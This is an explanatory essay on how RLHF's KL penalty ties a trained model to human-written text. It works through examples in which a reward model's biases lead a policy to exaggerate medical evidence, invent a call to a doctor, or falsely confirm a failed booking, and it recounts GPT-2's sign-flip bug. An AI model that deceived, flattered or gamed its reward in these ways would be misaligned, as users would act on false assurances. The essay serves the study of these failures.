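# Human-written text as the anchor for trained language models: what a KL penalty does and does not prevent

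## How a penalty ties a trained model to human-written text

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote and much of which comes from the web. The resulting pretrained model can plausibly continue a recipe, a quarrel or a legal brief, but nothing in its training favours a helpful continuation over an unhelpful one.

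Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a later stage that supplies this preference. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model is then trained to score well with that second model. Most versions of RLHF also subtract a penalty, called the KL penalty, from the score when the replies stray from what a fixed earlier model would have written. Since the earlier model learned from human-written text, directly or through other models, the penalty keeps the trained model writing more or less as people do, which discourages gibberish. Its effect on flattery, misleading claims and lies is less obvious, because people write those too.

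### From human ratings to a score

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI were the first to use RLHF on a pretrained language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles. A year later, much the same group used the standard form of the procedure to train models to summarise Reddit posts.

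In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labelers a post with two summaries and asked which was better. They used about 64,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and outputs a single number as a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the gap between two summaries predicts which one the labeler chose. A one-point gap amounts to a prediction that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring summary about 73% of the time, and a three-point gap raises that to 95%.

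The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. No person reads the summaries at this step. In the 2019 experiments, the policy went through two million rounds of writing and scoring, and for the style tasks, all of those scores were based on 5,000 human comparisons.

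### The penalty in one formula

With the penalty, the quantity that the policy trains to raise is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the reply and *r* the reward model's score. The policy is π, and π with the subscript "ref" is the fixed reference model that the policy should not move too far from. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty for moving away counts.

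Suppose a reply is twenty times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.05 the deduction is about 0.15 points. A reply that is equally probable under both models has no deduction, and one that is less probable under the policy gets a small bonus.

The average of this logarithm over the policy's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues steered the divergence towards 8 nats, at which a typical continuation is about 3,000 times as probable as it was before training. They raised β when the divergence exceeded the target and lowered it when the divergence fell short. Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course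 on training methods, that developers now mostly set a small constant β instead, such as the 0.05 used in one current code base.

Swapping the two models in the formula would change the penalty. The penalty is averaged over the policy's replies, so it is large where the policy puts probability on replies that the reference model would almost never produce, but small where the policy only stops producing some of the reference model's replies.

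### Why developers added it

A reward model is trained on a small sample of text from a narrow range, and its scores can mean very little outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, each with a weaker penalty than the last, and asking labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labelers rated them lower while the predicted score kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgment.

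*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) states the problem formally. The reward model is trained on replies from the reference model but later scores replies from the policy, which resemble the training examples less as the policy moves further from the reference model. Limiting the KL divergence therefore limits how much the replies can differ from those examples. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as a way to keep the policy near "the range where r is valid".

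The 2019 paper gives two further reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, because a policy that always gives the same answer diverges a long way from a reference model that gives many. In the style tasks, the team also relied on it to keep the stories coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style.

None of these reasons concerns honesty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes the penalty as "a last-resort hedge" that limits how far a faulty score can shift the policy but does not correct the score. If labelers tend to reward confident falsehoods and the reward model has learned this from them, it will overrate such falsehoods at any value of β.

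Most RLHF still uses the penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty is less standard where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. The recipes for GLM-5 and for Moonshot AI's Kimi models from K2 to K3 omit it there. So does TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal, whose developers found that a small penalty made training collapses milder but lowered the reward. However, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which a well-designed penalty improves both reasoning and stability. Lambert attributes the trend away from the penalty to checkable rewards being much harder to over-optimise than reward models. The penalty thus remains mainly where models are trained on human opinion, which is also where they can gain the most reward from flattery.

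### Which model serves as the reference

In 2019 the reference model was nearly a pure model of web text. It was GPT-2, with some extra training on novels for the style tasks. Stiennon and colleagues then used a narrower model, which they had first trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. Today the reference is "most often the instruction tuned model", according to Lambert, which is a pretrained model trained further on requests paired with good answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, also describes the reference as usually the supervised fine-tuned model. An earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning can also be used.

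Some developers replace the reference during training, which loosens the tie to the original. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) quantifies this effect for training that runs in rounds, where each round takes the previous round's result as its new reference. After *k* rounds, the ideal policy is the one that a single round would give with β divided by *k*. Ten rounds at a β of 0.1 therefore amount to one round at 0.01 with the original reference. This equivalence holds only for perfectly optimised policies. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference gave better true results than lowering β.

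The choice of reference model matters because a tuned model's base rates can differ from those of the pretrained model it came from. The base rate of a behaviour is the probability that the reference model shows it on a given prompt. Someone who posts a poem on a forum and asks for opinions may get mockery, advice, polite praise or a change of subject, and a pretrained model will reproduce something like that mixture. A model tuned on the answers of a courteous assistant should mock much less. It may well lie less too, if the people who wrote or chose its examples cared about accuracy, but it is doubtful that it would praise less.

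Some evidence suggests that tuning lowers the rate of falsehood. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI compared its InstructGPT models with the GPT-3 models they were tuned from. The tuned models were more truthful, by a small but significant margin, on a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and they made things up less often. One of the smallest tuned models did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model it came from. These models had been through RLHF as well as supervised tuning, so the comparison does not give the base rate of an ordinary reference model. A behaviour that tuning makes rare on ordinary requests can also be common on others. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, the tuned models produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did.

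### Deception, manipulation, persuasion and flattery

Deception and lying have no agreed definitions, but two papers offer workable ones. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) adapts its definition of deception from the study of animal signals. A system deceives when a person takes its output as a sign of something that is false, responds in a way that would be appropriate if it were true, and thereby benefits the system. Withholding information can count. If an assistant falsely reports that it has checked a set of figures, and the user rates the answer highly for its thoroughness, the assistant has deceived the user, whether or not it intended anything. The benefit to the system separates deception from plain error, and under RLHF that benefit is a higher reward. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines a lie as a false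 statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for its truth.

Manipulation is broader. For Kenton and colleagues, it includes any communication that benefits the system by bypassing a person's reasoning, inducing a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or putting the person under pressure. For example, a system might tell a user that her friends would think less of her if she cancelled a subscription. Manipulation doesn't require a falsehood. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe someone who tells another person about real, recent plane crashes to keep him off a plane.

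Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when the other person knows about the attempt and goes along with it. A speech that argues openly for a new tax is an example. They call it coercion when the person is aware of the influence but does not assent, and manipulation when the person is unaware of it.

Flattery is praise or agreement offered to please, whether or not it is deserved, such as telling a beginner that his first story is ready for publication. Kenton and colleagues list charm and compliments as manipulation tactics when they serve to move a person from one choice to another. Researchers on language models usually speak of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, especially by agreeing with their false beliefs.

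Several of these are wrong only in some settings. Persuasion is an ordinary service when a user asks for help with a speech, and praise for good work is accurate. White lies are harder to judge. Many people think them harmless, but Kenton and colleagues count them as deception because they think users should be able to rely on what an AI system tells them. Kenton and colleagues also concede that their definition of manipulation includes jokes, plot twists and graphic warnings about smoking, which few people would want to forbid. Lies told by a character in a novel are acceptable too, but a false assurance to someone who will act on it is much harder to excuse.

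### The argument, step by step

The case against relying on the penalty to prevent deceit is short.

1. The penalty depends on two probabilities, the policy's and the reference model's. For a reply to which the policy gives a certain probability, the deduction is smaller the more probable the reply is under the reference model.
2. The reference model's probabilities derive from text that people wrote, either directly or through a pretrained ancestor.
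3. People deceive, flatter and manipulate one another, and their writing is full of examples.
4. A model that predicts such writing well must therefore give deceitful replies a real probability in situations where people would deceive.
5. So the penalty does not single out deceit. An honest reply and a dishonest one incur the same deduction if they are equally probable under both models.

Carroll and colleagues state the link between the third step and the fourth most directly. They write that the "simplest way that manipulation could arise in language models" is imitation of manipulative behaviour in internet data. They mention novels as one source of examples and expect a suitable prompt to elicit the behaviour. On this account, a model can manipulate before it is trained on any reward. Evans and colleagues make a parallel argument about falsehood. When asked what happens if you smash a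 mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, and it also repeated the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains. Evans and colleagues argue that a larger model with the same objective would imitate such answers better. These examples show models imitating honest mistakes, not lies, so it is an inference, though a natural one, that they would imitate deceit in the same way.

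The fourth step is the most doubtful, because "a real probability" could mean one reply in three or one in a million, and instruction tuning may have changed that probability a lot. The penalty does not single out deceit, but it may still restrain it considerably where the base rate is low. The argument also does not show that a policy will learn to deceive. For that, the reward model has to score deceit above honesty, which depends on the people doing the rating. Carroll and colleagues think that RLHF probably does create an incentive to win approval by any available means, and suggest that an authoritative tone may already lead labelers to approve wrong answers. Evans and colleagues note that checking whether a statement is true takes time and effort, while anyone can see at once whether it is witty or appealing.

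### The case for staying near web text

Tomek Korbak, a researcher on language-model training, takes a more favourable view of the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about good text and the reward as evidence that updates it. In an online discussion of that work, one commenter called staying close to the original distribution something of a hack, and preferred to capture what one really cares about in the reward and then optimise it. Korbak replied, under the heading *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, that "maybe web text is already approximately aligned with human preferences" and needs only a small adjustment. If so, the reward model has to be right only about text that resembles web text and can be useless on everything else. He added that a good Bayesian should not trust a reward model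 blindly in any case.

He offered this as a possibility, and his later work starts from the drawbacks of human-written text. *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, which he and several colleagues published in 2023, begins by noting that internet text includes falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and faulty code, and looks for ways to keep a model from imitating them during pretraining.

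Most human writing is not meant to deceive, and a model that stays near it inherits a great deal of common sense and ordinary decency that no reward model could specify from a few thousand comparisons. But RLHF searches that writing, within the limits of the penalty, for whatever scores highest, rather than averaging over it. Korbak's division of labour works as long as the reward model judges human-like text correctly, but skilful lies are also human-like text, and people often misjudge them.

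## What the penalty charges for gibberish and what it charges for a lie

How far a policy moves towards a well-rated lie depends on how often the reference model produces the lie, how much extra reward the lie earns, and the penalty weight β. A short formula relates these quantities for a fully optimised policy.

### The best policy under the penalty

For any one prompt, the policy divides a total probability of 1 among all possible replies. Each reply has a penalised score, which is its reward minus the deduction for straying from the reference model. If one reply has a higher penalised score than another, moving some probability to it raises the average. As its probability grows, so does its deduction, and the gap closes. Under the best policy, therefore, all replies have the same penalised score. Solving for the probabilities gives

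$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z(x)* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula in a few lines of calculus. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Replies with equal rewards keep their old proportions, and a reply that the reference model could never produce stays impossible.

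Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley base their Bayesian reading on this formula, which has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference model's probability is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy is the revised belief. For instance, when β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is inoffensive, the best policy writes just as the reference model would if someone kept only its inoffensive replies.

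On this reading, a policy trained without a prior eventually gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring reply, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The reading also separates training failures where the reward defines the wrong target from those where the optimisation misses the target. A reward that favours misleading replies defines the wrong target, so better optimisation only brings the policy closer to it.

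The weight β sets how much the evidence counts. Dividing the reward by 0.1 has the same effect as seeing the same evidence ten times. In Stiennon et al., a one-point reward gap corresponded to a 73% preference, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. A one-point advantage multiplies a reply's odds by the same 2.7 when β is 1, but by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A mild preference among labelers then becomes a near-certainty in the policy, even though labelers in two of the best-known RLHF projects agreed only about 70% of the time, according to figures cited by Korbak et al.

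### Two lies and some gibberish

For example, a woman might ask an assistant whether a herbal remedy will help her sleep, when the evidence for it is weak. 95% of the reference model's replies describe the evidence as weak, and the other 5% claim that studies have proved the remedy effective, as people often write. Labelers like good news, so the reward model scores the exaggerated claim one point above the honest answer. The KL penalty's weight, β, is 0.1.

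When all replies of one kind earn the same reward, the formula reduces to a statement about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{misleading})}{\pi^*(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{misleading})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{honest})}\times \exp\left(\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}\right)$$

The assistant starts out exaggerating in 5% of its replies, which is odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 22,000 gives about 1,160 to 1, so the assistant now exaggerates in 99.9% of its replies.

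This policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 3 nats. If a policy writes only replies that have a total probability of *p* under the reference model, and scales their probabilities up equally, each reply becomes 1/*p* times as likely. The logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities is then ln(1/*p*) for every reply, so the average, which is the KL divergence, is also ln(1/*p*). For a base rate of 5%, that is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. With β at 0.1, the switch adds 0.95 points of reward and 0.3 points of penalty.

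Suppose the reward model has a flaw and scores certain strings of gibberish five points above the honest answer. The reference model has a total probability of e^−100 of writing any of them. (For comparison, a specific sequence of nine tokens, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance, has a probability of about e^−97.) The five extra points multiply the odds of gibberish by e^50, but that only raises them to e^−50, so the policy almost never writes it. Switching entirely to gibberish would add 100 nats of KL divergence, and the resulting 10-point penalty would outweigh the 5-point gain in reward.

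A much rarer lie falls between these cases. Once in a million replies, the reference model says it has phoned the woman's doctor, who recommends the remedy. This lie also scores one point above the honest answer. Training raises its odds to about 0.022, so it appears in roughly 2% of replies. Telling it in every reply would incur a penalty of 13.8 nats, or 1.38 points, which is more than the point it would gain. If the developers halve β, that penalty falls to 0.69 points, and the trained model tells the lie in nearly every reply.

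| Reply | Base rate | Extra reward | Cost of a full switch | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated claim | 5% | 1 point | 3.0 nats | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| Invented phone call | 1 in a million | 1 point | 13.8 nats | 2% | 99.8% |
| Gibberish | e^−100 | 5 points | 100 nats | about 2 × 10^−22 | 50% |

Each row of the table compares one kind of reply with honest answers alone. In the last entry, where β is 0.05, five points of extra reward exactly offset the penalty for 100 nats, and half the replies are gibberish. The protection against gibberish therefore also depends on how large the reward model's errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty fails when those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning enormous overestimates are too common. More generally, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a small enough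 β lets any advantage in reward outweigh closeness to the reference model.

### A charge for rarity

The penalty depends on how rare a reply is under the base model, regardless of whether it is harmful. An accurate reply with a 5% base rate and a one-point advantage would also rise to 99.9%, with the same KL divergence of 3 nats. If only one reply in twenty tells a beginner that his story needs more work, a policy that always tells him so also diverges by 3 nats.

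A low base rate gives some protection against a lie, but the penalty grows only logarithmically as the lie gets rarer. Each tenfold reduction in the base rate adds 2.3 nats, or 0.23 points at a β of 0.1. If instruction tuning cut the exaggerated claim from 5% of replies to 0.5%, the optimised policy would still make it 99.1% of the time. With a one-point advantage, a lie ends up in most replies if its base rate is above about 1 in 22,000. Correcting the reward reduces the lie much more. If the labelers' bias towards the exaggerated claim shrank from 1 point to 0.2, the claim would appear in 28% of replies even at its original base rate of 5%.

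Setting a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing β leads to the same conclusion. The targets of 6 and 10 nats used in some of the GPT-2 experiments would allow a complete switch to behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 400 and 1 in 22,000, respectively.

Real replies of the same kind earn different rewards, and the highest-scoring ones have the most influence on the optimised policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a behaviour becomes more common when it is positively correlated, under the reference model, with the exponential of the reward. The odds formula is a simple case of this result. Two kinds of reply should therefore be compared by their average exp(*r*/β), which can differ sharply from their average reward. Suppose that labelers catch 99 of every 100 exaggerated claims, which then score a point below the honest answer, while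 the hundredth is skilful enough to score a point above it. Exaggeration scores almost a full point worse on average, but the optimised policy still exaggerates about 92% of the time, nearly always skilfully.

These figures describe a fully optimised policy, and real training can fall short of one. An algorithm such as PPO learns from replies that the policy writes, so it cannot reinforce a lie that never appears in them. At their original rates, the invented phone call would appear about twice in two million replies, the number Ziegler and colleagues used, and the exaggerated claim would appear 100,000 times. Training may therefore miss a rare lie that would be rewarded, but it is very unlikely to miss one as common as the exaggerated claim.

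Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare replies more steeply than KL because it averages the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. The penalty for switching entirely to replies with total probability *p* is then 1/*p* − 1. That is 19 for the exaggerated claim and about a million for the invented phone call, whereas the KL penalty for the phone call is less than five times that for the exaggeration. They tested both penalties on a language model, using a small reward model as the training target and a larger one as a stand-in for the truth. The reference policy scored 16.4 on the larger model. Training with no penalty lowered this to 9.2, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with the chi-squared penalty to 16.9. The chi-squared penalty would deter the phone call much more strongly than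 KL, but it still doesn't take harm into account.

### Drawing many replies and keeping the best

Developers can also raise the reward without any further training, by drawing N replies from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest score. The usual figure for the KL divergence of this best-of-N method is

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which comes to 1.4 nats for ten replies, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand.

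In the sleep remedy example, best-of-N returns the exaggerated claim whenever any of the N replies contains it. That happens 64% of the time with 20 replies and 99.4% of the time with 100. It takes about 138 replies to match the trained policy's 99.9%.

The formula gives 3.6 nats for a hundred replies, more than the 3.0 nats expected from a full switch to the exaggerated claim. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. In their example of a model with only two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.7 nats, however many replies are drawn, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every individual reply is improbable and no two score the same, as is common with long replies.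 In that case, the extra divergence comes from selection among the exaggerated claims themselves. If every one of them outscores every honest answer, about 2.9 of the 3.6 nats come from switching to exaggeration and the rest from picking its best-scoring versions.

Best-of-N picks the reply with the highest reward, whether it leads by 0.01 points or by five. Under the KL penalty with β at 0.1, a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only 1.1. But best-of-N can return only a reply it has drawn. With a hundred replies per prompt, the invented phone call would be among them for about one prompt in 10,000, and the gibberish for practically none.

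### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a limited optimiser with a guarantee about harm. It ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution. MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), suggests that the base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to perform them.

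Because the quantilizer draws only from a fraction *q* of the base distribution, no action can become more than 1/*q* times as probable as it was. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times the harm it does, so it can also grow by a factor of at most 1/*q*. Choosing from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times.

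The bound works well against strange plans. In MIRI's example, a system told to cure cancer could reduce cancer rates by spreading some other terminal illness. People hardly ever do that, so a quantilizer based on human behaviour would hardly ever do it either. The bound is weaker against ordinary dishonesty because people are already dishonest fairly often, and a multiple of that rate can be high. In the sleep example, a quantilizer that takes the top 5% of replies will return only exaggerated claims. Their share rises from 5% to 100%, exactly the factor of 20 that the bound allows.

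However, the bound restricts rare lies much more tightly than a limit on KL divergence does. A top-5% quantilizer, which diverges from its base distribution by ln 20, or 3 nats, can tell the one-in-a-million lie about the phone call at most 20 times in a million replies. Another policy with the same divergence could tell it in roughly 26% of its replies and leave the proportions among the rest unchanged. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use all of the permitted divergence on one lie.

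The guarantee has conditions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the designer's wishes into a stated reward and an unstated one, which human demonstrations must convey. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the unstated part has an upper limit, for instance if it consists only of harms to avoid. If it has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Carey also tried the method on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilizers did better by the true measure than agents that fully optimised a flawed score, but one of them clearly beat imitation only on the robot. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing from the top 10% can make an action up to ten times as probable, so ten successive choices can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as probable.

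### Strings and outcomes

The penalty compares the probabilities of strings of text and does not measure their consequences. When an assistant tries to book a flight and the airline's system returns an error, "your booking is confirmed" differs from "your booking failed" by only a few words, but the false confirmation can leave a traveller stranded at the airport.

The deduction for a whole reply is the sum of the deductions for its tokens. In the false confirmation, most of it comes from the word "confirmed". The pleasantries that follow are natural after a confirmation, so they add almost nothing to the deduction. If the reference model gives "confirmed" a 5% chance at that point, always choosing it adds about 3 nats, however long the message is.

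A small change of wording can still incur a large penalty, though, because the reference model's probabilities also depend on the error message. A well-tuned model might continue that message with "confirmed" once in a million times, which would raise the penalty to 13.8 nats. If the error never appears in the conversation, the reference model may well assign the confirmation a higher probability than a report of failure, since people presumably write many more messages about successful bookings than about failed ones. The penalty would then be lower for the false statement than for the true one.

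The LessWrong post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* is more hopeful. It begins with a thought experiment about a device that grants wishes literally. Someone asks it to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing the building up. The post argues that today's training methods shift probability in small steps from what a model already does, so the model will rarely find such a solution unless similar ones have worked for it before. Much of this argument concerns limits on how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, but many small updates can still add up to a large change, which is why a fixed reference model matters. The post also concedes that training should ideally minimise the change in outcomes rather than in actions.

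A commenter replied that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence, discouraging gibberish but doing little to regulate long-term plans, and that a model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to cheating. The arithmetic supports each side in a different case. If a plan needs many steps that are each improbable under the reference model, the penalty applies at every step, but if it consists of ordinary sentences with one dishonest turn, the penalty applies only at that turn.

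Work on reasoning models supports the idea that a few tokens can account for most of a change. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses models that earn reward when their final answer matches the majority of their own attempts. Because the penalty adds up over tokens, a model can gain this reward with the least penalty by changing the final answer and leaving the reasoning before it alone. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, compared a mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning. In one version, more than 83% of token positions showed almost no change in probabilities, even though training had used no KL penalty. In another, the figure exceeded 98%. Replacing a few of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices lowered its accuracy to the original level. Presumably, a few changed tokens could also make answers worse.

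Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising differences in the situations a policy brings about instead of differences in its actions. Their example is a simulated diabetes patient, with a flawed reward that favours saving money on insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin at each step takes actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The best action-based KL penalty they found did no better for the patient than the reference policy, while the outcome-based penalties did considerably better. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two approaches are equivalent, because their model of the situation contains only the conversation and not the traveller at the airport. They expect the approaches to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

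Penalising unusual outcomes is also difficult, because a good outcome can be as unusual as a bad one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested such a penalty in four small simulated worlds. In two of them, no weight on the penalty in any run ranked a policy with the right goal above both a cautious policy that never changed and one that exploited the flawed reward. In those two worlds, a penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement.

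## GPT-2 in 2019: gibberish without the penalty, explicit text with it

If these calculations are right, the penalty should stop gibberish far more reliably than it stops objectionable text of a kind people often write. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments, GPT-2 wrote gibberish when trained without the penalty, and fluent pornography when a bug rewarded the worst-rated text but left the penalty working.

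### The story-writing tasks

The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For the style tasks, the reference model was this GPT-2 trained further on BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books, mostly fiction. The policy started as a copy of the reference model. It took an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from one of the books and generated the next 24, which is a sentence or two.

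Labelers saw an excerpt with four possible continuations. For the sentiment task, they picked the most positive and happy continuation, and for the descriptiveness task, the one with the most vivid physical detail. Reward models trained on 5,000 of these choices worked about as well as ones trained on 20,000.

The KL divergence target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, and β could change by at most 2% after each batch of continuations. The divergence can exceed a target of this kind. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reproduction of the style tasks from OpenAI's released code. One sentiment run, with a larger GPT-2, reached 17.5 nats against a target of 6, apparently because a newer software library made the early updates too large.

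The reference model was also somewhat more predictable than the books it had learned from, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer. A token that had been 1,000 times less likely than another became about 19,000 times less likely, which increased the penalty for odd word choices.

When the policy was trained with the penalty, labelers preferred its continuations to the reference model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness.

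### Training with no penalty

To see what the penalty contributed, the researchers replaced the labelers with an automatic score. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to estimate how likely a text was to be positive, and used its score as the reward. A score of 0 meant a 50% probability that the text was positive, and a score of 8 meant 99.97%.

Without a penalty, the policy reached an average score of about 8. The paper prints the policy's continuations of three excerpts, about a woman in love, a remark on someone's clothes and an aircraft that exploded. All three continuations are the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", with an exclamation mark at either end. The classifier was trained on real reviews, and the near-certain rating it gave this string did not reflect whether a reader would find it happy.

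The researchers then tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being unpredictable. The output became more varied, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly" and scattered first names, but it was still gibberish and still scored about 8. The KL penalty also encourages variety, but since variety alone didn't keep the text readable, the penalty must have worked mostly through its other effect, keeping the policy close to natural language.

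A policy that always wrote the same 24-token string would diverge from the reference model by 110 nats, eleven times the target for sentiment, even if the reference model gave each token a 1% chance.

When the researchers trained on the same classifier with the penalty, the policy wrote English, but its text still reflected what the classifier rewarded. One excerpt ends with a woman named Ailia rising to her feet in front of a man named Gunnar. In one of the reference model's continuations, someone refuses to fight. The trained policy continued with "I love this. I love this whole room", which sounds like a customer review in the middle of an adventure story. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier in 77% of cases.

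The paper prints nine continuations for the sentiment task from the policy trained on human choices. Seven of them contain a smile, while none of the reference model's nine does. In all three continuations of a scene where three people walk up to the counter of a police station, an officer smiles at them. Nine samples are too few to establish a rate, but the penalty would be expected to allow this kind of shortcut. Characters in novels often smile, so a policy can make them smile more without moving far from the reference model.

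Training without a KL penalty doesn't always lead to gibberish. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, with the penalty coefficient β set to zero and a reward that a program could check. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, which he calls a healthy pattern. Even so, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading models trained on checkable rewards increasingly use ungrammatical and sometimes illegible language. The paper attributes this to the reward depending only on the final answer, which leaves nothing to keep the preceding reasoning in ordinary language. GPT-2's reward encouraged gibberish more directly, because the classifier scored the gibberish itself.

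### The reversed reward

The explicit text resulted from a bug introduced when someone reorganised part of the code. The bug "flipped the sign of the reward", in the paper's words, so the policy was trained to write what labelers liked least. According to the paper, this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept to natural language. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt it was continuing. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished.

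Taken literally, the account doesn't explain why the text was fluent. Training normally maximizes *r* − β*K*, where *r* is the score and *K* is the log ratio used in the penalty. Reversing the sign of each term once gives −*r* + β*K*, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model and should produce gibberish. For the text to be fluent, the penalty must keep its usual sign, as in −*r* − β*K*. That would happen if the bug reversed the penalty and then the whole expression, since the second reversal would restore the penalty's sign.

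Neither the paper nor OpenAI's 2019 blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, explains what in the code caused the bug. The pseudonymous Writer suggests in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* that someone may have deleted a minus sign in code used for both the score and the penalty. This guess fits the outcome. The released code computes the penalty separately for each token and then combines it with the score, so a sign error could occur in more than one place. The worked example in Hugging Face's write-up even adds β times the log ratio where the formula subtracts it.

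The policy settled on explicit text rather than sad text because of the labelers' instructions, which were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and not to choose it even when it was cheerful. A reward model trained on those choices would presumably score explicit passages below gloomy ones, and when the sign was reversed, the explicit passages scored highest.

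The reference model could also easily produce explicit text. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, examined BookCorpus and classed 26% of its books as romance. About 1.3% of sentences in the corpus contained a word from a standard list of obscenities, but these included both mild swearing and pornographic dialogue, so the figure does not measure how common explicit text was. Bandy and Vincent also found an explicit romance and warned that a model trained on many books like it would be prone to generating pornography.

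No one has published how often the original model wrote explicit text, but the rate did not need to be high. The sentiment task's usual KL target of 10 nats allows a complete switch to any kind of text that the original model would write more than about once in 22,000 samples. The target also applied to the average over all excerpts, so a switch to explicit text in a love scene would add little KL and leave room for more in a scene at a police station.

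In this run, the penalty made the result worse by keeping the policy's output readable while the reward pushed it towards whatever labelers most disliked. Text as garbled as the no-penalty samples would not have offended anyone. OpenAI called the bug remarkable because it produced "maximally bad output" instead of gibberish.

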